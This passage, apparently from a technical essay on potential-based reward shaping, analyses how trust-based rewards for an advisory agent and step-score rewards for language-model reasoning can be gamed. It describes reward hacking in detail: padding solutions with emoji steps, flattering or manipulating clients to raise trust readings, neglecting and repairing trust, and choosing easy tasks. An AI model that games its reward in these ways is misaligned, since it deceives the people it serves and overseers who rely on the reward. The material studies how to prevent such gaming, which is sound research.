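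The starting estimates matter because the agent compares each reward with its estimate. An agent that starts at 1 gets less than it estimated from every action, including the correct one, so it keeps switching to actions it has tried less. An agent that starts at −1 may get more than it estimated from a wrong move and repeat it.

A designer can't easily choose the starting estimates of a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko instead added a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones, which must stay at 0. In Mountain Car, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, agents solved the task reliably with only two of the constants tested. On the grid, when each step gave a reward of -1, the constant that suited the starting estimates also produced a large positive shaping reward whenever an episode ended, even if the agent had run out of time. In some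 runs the agent learned very quickly, but in others it got stuck returning to a square where an earlier episode had timed out.

The discount factor can also make early shaping rewards misleading. Take the Beta model's client at (20, 20), let the potential equal expected trust, and set γ = 0.9. A success raises trust from 0.500 to 0.512, but its shaping reward is 0.9 × 0.512 − 0.5 = −0.039. The shaping reward for a failure is −0.071. Success still gets the higher reward, but an agent that starts with estimates of zero receives a penalty the first time it does the right thing. By Müller and Kudenko's formula, trust would have to rise by more than 0.056 in one step for the shaping reward to be positive. At γ = 0.99, a rise of about 0.005 is enough.

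Shifting the potential down doesn't fix this. If the potential is trust minus 1, the success earns a reward of 0.061, but the failure also earns a positive reward, 0.029. Over a whole relationship the discounted terms cancel in both versions, but they may not cancel in the agent's estimates if training ends early.

### Leaving out the discount

Removing the discount from the shaping term, which leaves Φ(s′) − Φ(s), ensures that every rise in trust gives a positive reward. But if the agent still discounts its return, this change also adds an implicit bonus of (1 − γ)Φ(s′) for the level of trust.

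In version B, with Φ(low) = 0 and γ = 0.9, an adviser who always agrees gets no shaping reward and still returns 10. An adviser who is candid whenever trust is high pays Φ(high) for losing trust and gets the same amount back one step later, when it is worth only 0.9 as much. The return from candour is therefore

(4 − 0.1 × Φ(high)) / 0.19

The return from candour is 19.5 when Φ(high) = 3, 10 when it is 21, and 5.3 when it is 30. When Φ(high) is above 21, agreeing earns a higher return than candour. The error is less dangerous when the discount factor is closer to 1. At γ = 0.99, agreeing earns more only if Φ(high) exceeds 201.

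The opposite mismatch can be worse for trust. Suppose the designer computes the shaping term with a discount of 0.9 and later trains the adviser with 0.99 so that it plans further ahead. In version A, with Φ(high) = 30, steady service now earns 1 + 27 − 30 = −2 per step, for a return of −200. Alternately lapsing and repairing earns −30 and then 27, for a return of −164. The adviser therefore does best by neglecting the client, even though the potential is higher for high trust.

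In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents to carry items around a simulated factory without colliding or leaving the marked paths. They used a discount of 1 in the shaping term, while the learning algorithms used 0.95 in most experiments. They judged the practical effect of this mismatch negligible, at least in their case, and pointed to a scenario in which both discounts were 1.

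That is weak evidence that mismatches are harmless. The scenario with matching discounts also had a different number of agents and added emergency signals, so the comparison wasn't controlled. More importantly, Ritz and colleagues used no task reward apart from the potential differences, so there was no separate objective for the mismatch to distort. With matching discounts and a final potential of 0, exact shaping would have given every policy the same total reward and left the agents nothing to optimise, so policy invariance can't explain whatever they learned in that scenario.

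### A humanoid robot learning to run

Jeon, Heim and colleagues provide a more useful test in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*. They trained a simulated humanoid to run at commanded speeds, first with a basic reward alone and then with three extra terms for an upright torso, a target height and well-placed legs. The robot received these terms directly at every step in one version, while in the other they served as potentials, so it received only the changes in them.

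The potential-based version learned only slightly faster. Its results were more consistent over ten runs, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for the direct terms and 2.025 for the basic reward alone. The difference was larger when the researchers varied each term's weight from a tenth to ten times its usual value. Heavily weighted direct terms made the running worse, especially the term for an upright torso, because a running body naturally leans and sways. The same changes in weight did far less harm with the potential-based terms.

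Shaping still affected how the robot ran. With the basic reward alone, the robot often ran with its legs turned inward, and both kinds of shaping corrected this. But the direct term kept the robot's average height at 0.596 metres, close to the target of 0.60, while the potential-based term left it at 0.639. A designer who wants easy tuning would prefer the potential-based term, but one who insists on a particular height would prefer the direct term.

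Jeon and colleagues did not test the exact form. They found that discounting the potential made learning unstable, so they used a discount factor of 1 in the shaping term and 0.99 in the learner, knowingly giving up exact invariance. The mismatch added a hidden bonus of 1% of the potential at each step. A direct term with the same weight is a hundred times as large, which probably explains much of the tolerance. The result supports a nearly exact form with γ close to 1 in one simulated robot, but it provides little evidence about long relationships, in which a small bonus can add up.

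### When trust is only an estimate

A running robot can measure its own height, but it has to estimate a person's trust. An inaccurate estimate doesn't by itself break the guarantee. If the designer computes trust from the agent's record with a fixed formula and includes that record in the state, the terms still cancel, and the error only makes the guidance worse.

The terms stop cancelling if the estimate changes between arrival in a state and departure from it. Suppose the potential is three times measured trust, and the adviser ends every meeting with a compliment. The client reports a trust of 0.8 right after the meeting and 0.7 at the start of the next one. If the designer uses the first reading for arrival and the second for departure, the shaping reward adds 2.4 and subtracts only 2.1, so the adviser gains 0.3 per meeting from a compliment whose effect wears off. Using a single reading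 for both would remove the gain.

Scores from a language model create a similar risk. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* prompts the model for a potential between 0 and 1 and forces any answer outside that range back into it. The paper warns that the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based if more than about 1% of the answers are malformed or out of range.

Many designers also want to keep training the trust model while the agent learns. The guarantee still holds if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. This is hard to arrange with the many algorithms that save each step and learn from it again later, because the potential may have changed by then.

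Bahrpeyma distinguishes several ways of handling those saved steps. Suppose the designer has raised Φ(high) from 3 to 6 in version B but updates only the arrival term. A saved step of agreement then earns 1 + 0.9 × 6 − 3 = 3.4. An adviser trained entirely on such steps would value constant agreement at 34 and candour at 30.8, so the update would have changed the best policy from candour to agreement. Updating both terms avoids this, because each saved step then has the exact form for the current potential. But every further revision changes the rewards again, and the agent has to adjust its estimates.

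Keeping both original terms preserves the rewards the agent actually received, but a batch of saved steps then mixes many versions of the potential, so the agent is again fitting its estimates to a target that keeps changing. Bahrpeyma proposes freezing the potential for a period and clearing or reweighting the saved steps before each revision, which means reusing less experience, but found no controlled study comparing these options. *Length Value Model* (2026), on predicting how much text a language model has left to write, also notes that the standard guarantee doesn't directly apply if the potential and the policy change together.

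The potential can also depend on the agent's own value estimates or network weights. A designer could in principle treat these as part of the state, but a guarantee for that enlarged problem doesn't imply one for the original task. Such arguments have gone wrong before. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to turn any ordinary reward into a potential by learning a second value function. In 2022, Behboudian and colleagues proved that the conversion protects only the first action of an episode, so later actions can be worse for the original task.

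Bahrpeyma recommends reporting separately whether shaping preserves the objective, whether training remains stable, and whether the source of the shaping signal stays accurate as the agent's behaviour changes. An exact potential addresses only the first. For example, a trust model fitted to an adviser's early clients could be badly wrong about later ones.

### Bonuses that depend on the action

Some useful bonuses, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar places, depend on the agent's whole history. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent such a bonus in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where points are rare and episodes can be very long. They deducted all of the bonus at the end of each episode.

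The agent never scored. To cancel a small early bonus, a deduction made much later must be far larger than the bonus. With γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps requires a deduction of about 23,000. Cancelling each bonus sooner worked better, but still did worse than leaving the exploration bonus uncorrected. A method that faded the bonus to zero halfway through training did well at first, then declined as the bonus disappeared.

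Their own method compares the bonus with the learner's estimates of how good each action is for the task. If an action looks worse for the task, the method reduces the bonus until the action also looks worse overall. If the action looks at least as good as the current policy, it raises the bonus where necessary. In version B, a single agreement lowers task return by 1.1 compared with candour. A trust bonus could therefore favour agreement by anything less than 1.1 without changing the best choice, whereas an exact potential can't favour it at all.

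A version that introduced this correction gradually scored significantly better than the plain exploration bonus over 20 runs of each. The proof assumes accurate value estimates and training that settles on a stable policy. If an adviser's value estimates wrongly rank agreement as best for the task, the correction would adjust its bonus to preserve that mistake. Forbes and colleagues have widened the range of safe bonuses, but a designer still can't use one to keep trust high if doing so permanently reduces task performance.

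### Paying language models for steps of reasoning

Language models that solve mathematics problems provide a clear test for comparing rewards for a level with rewards for a change. A *process reward model* scores each step of a written solution for correctness. Developers hoped these scores would help models learn more than they would from a single reward for the right final answer.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes a small model trained on the sum of its step scores plus a reward for a correct answer. The model learned to pad its solutions. In one case it kept adding steps that contained a single word or an emoji, each scoring between 0.12 and 0.20, until the total reached 146. A correct answer had a weight of only 5, so 25 such steps at 0.2 were worth as much.

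The *Delta* method sets the last step's score to 0, then rewards each earlier step with its own score minus the next step's. If four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score. Further steps don't change the total, so padding brings no extra reward. A second method, *Clip*, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to 0, so a step can lose reward but never gain it.

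| Training reward | Accuracy on the MATH test |
| --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 24.90% |
| Correct answer only | 30.58% |
| Correct answer + step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answer + Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answer + Clip and Delta | 31.44% |

The figure for plain step scores comes from early in training, before accuracy fell further. Delta prevented the collapse but barely improved on rewarding the answer alone. It also isn't exactly policy-invariant, because the first step's score remains in the total, so a model could still gain up to 1 by opening with a high-scoring step. Gao and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters, so current models may not improve by the same amount.

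The problem persists in more recent work. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) acknowledges that a model trained with its method can split one large step into many small ones to earn more reward. If a step raises a score from 0.4 to 0.6, rewarding the change in score instead would give a total of 0.2 however many pieces the model splits the step into. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly contrasts a one-time bonus for a milestone, which can't accumulate, with a bonus at every step, which can favour longer episodes. A chatbot rewarded for high trust after every message could likewise earn more reward by keeping someone talking.

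Recent methods reward changes in potential but differ in how they treat the final potential. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states the exact conditions for policy invariance: a matching discount and a final potential of 0. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) also claims policy invariance, but its step rewards add up to a bonus for the finished response. Unless something else cancels that bonus, it can change which response scores highest. Guo and colleagues' final-state term is designed to do this.

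Other researchers give up invariance on purpose. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) lets failed attempts keep their final potential as partial credit. *Tev* (2026) does something similar for long computer tasks but ensures that any attempt that passes the final check scores higher than any that fails. An agent that can't yet succeed may still learn to look as if it had made progress. *SHAPE* (2026) varies the discount with the length of each piece of reasoning, which reduces the reward for long-winded reasoning.

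Applied to social relations, *Tev*'s rule would mean that no amount of trust can make up for failing the client. Applying it requires a reliable check on whether the client was well served, which is available for mathematics problems but not for most advice.

### What each form blocks

If its conditions hold, exact shaping removes the extra reward a trust term would give for each of the four gaming routes. The bounded final-state potential still rewards trust at the end, so an agent may pursue some of those routes, but only while the expected loss of task return stays within ε.

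That limit doesn't cap the harm to the person. With ε = 30, an agent that could raise the final trust reading by flattery might earn up to 30 extra reward while losing nothing on the task. Guo and colleagues' version counts only correct recommendations, so flattery wouldn't raise the reading, but the robot could raise it by choosing easier sites if it were free to choose. In the table, "blocked" means that the trust term adds no incentive to take the route.

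| Route | Gain or level bonus | Exact potential | Bounded final-state potential |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Damage trust and repair it | A gain bonus can reward it; a level bonus does not | Blocked | Blocked, because only final trust counts |
| Avoid useful acts that lower trust | A level bonus can reward it | Blocked | Possible, with task loss capped at ε |
| Choose easy tasks to look reliable | Both can reward it | Blocked | Possible, with task loss capped at ε |
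| Change the person or the measurement | Both can reward it | Blocked if arrival and departure use the same reading | Possible, with task loss but not personal harm capped |
| Manipulate someone because the task reward already favours it | May discourage or encourage it | Not blocked | May discourage it if it lowers final trust enough |
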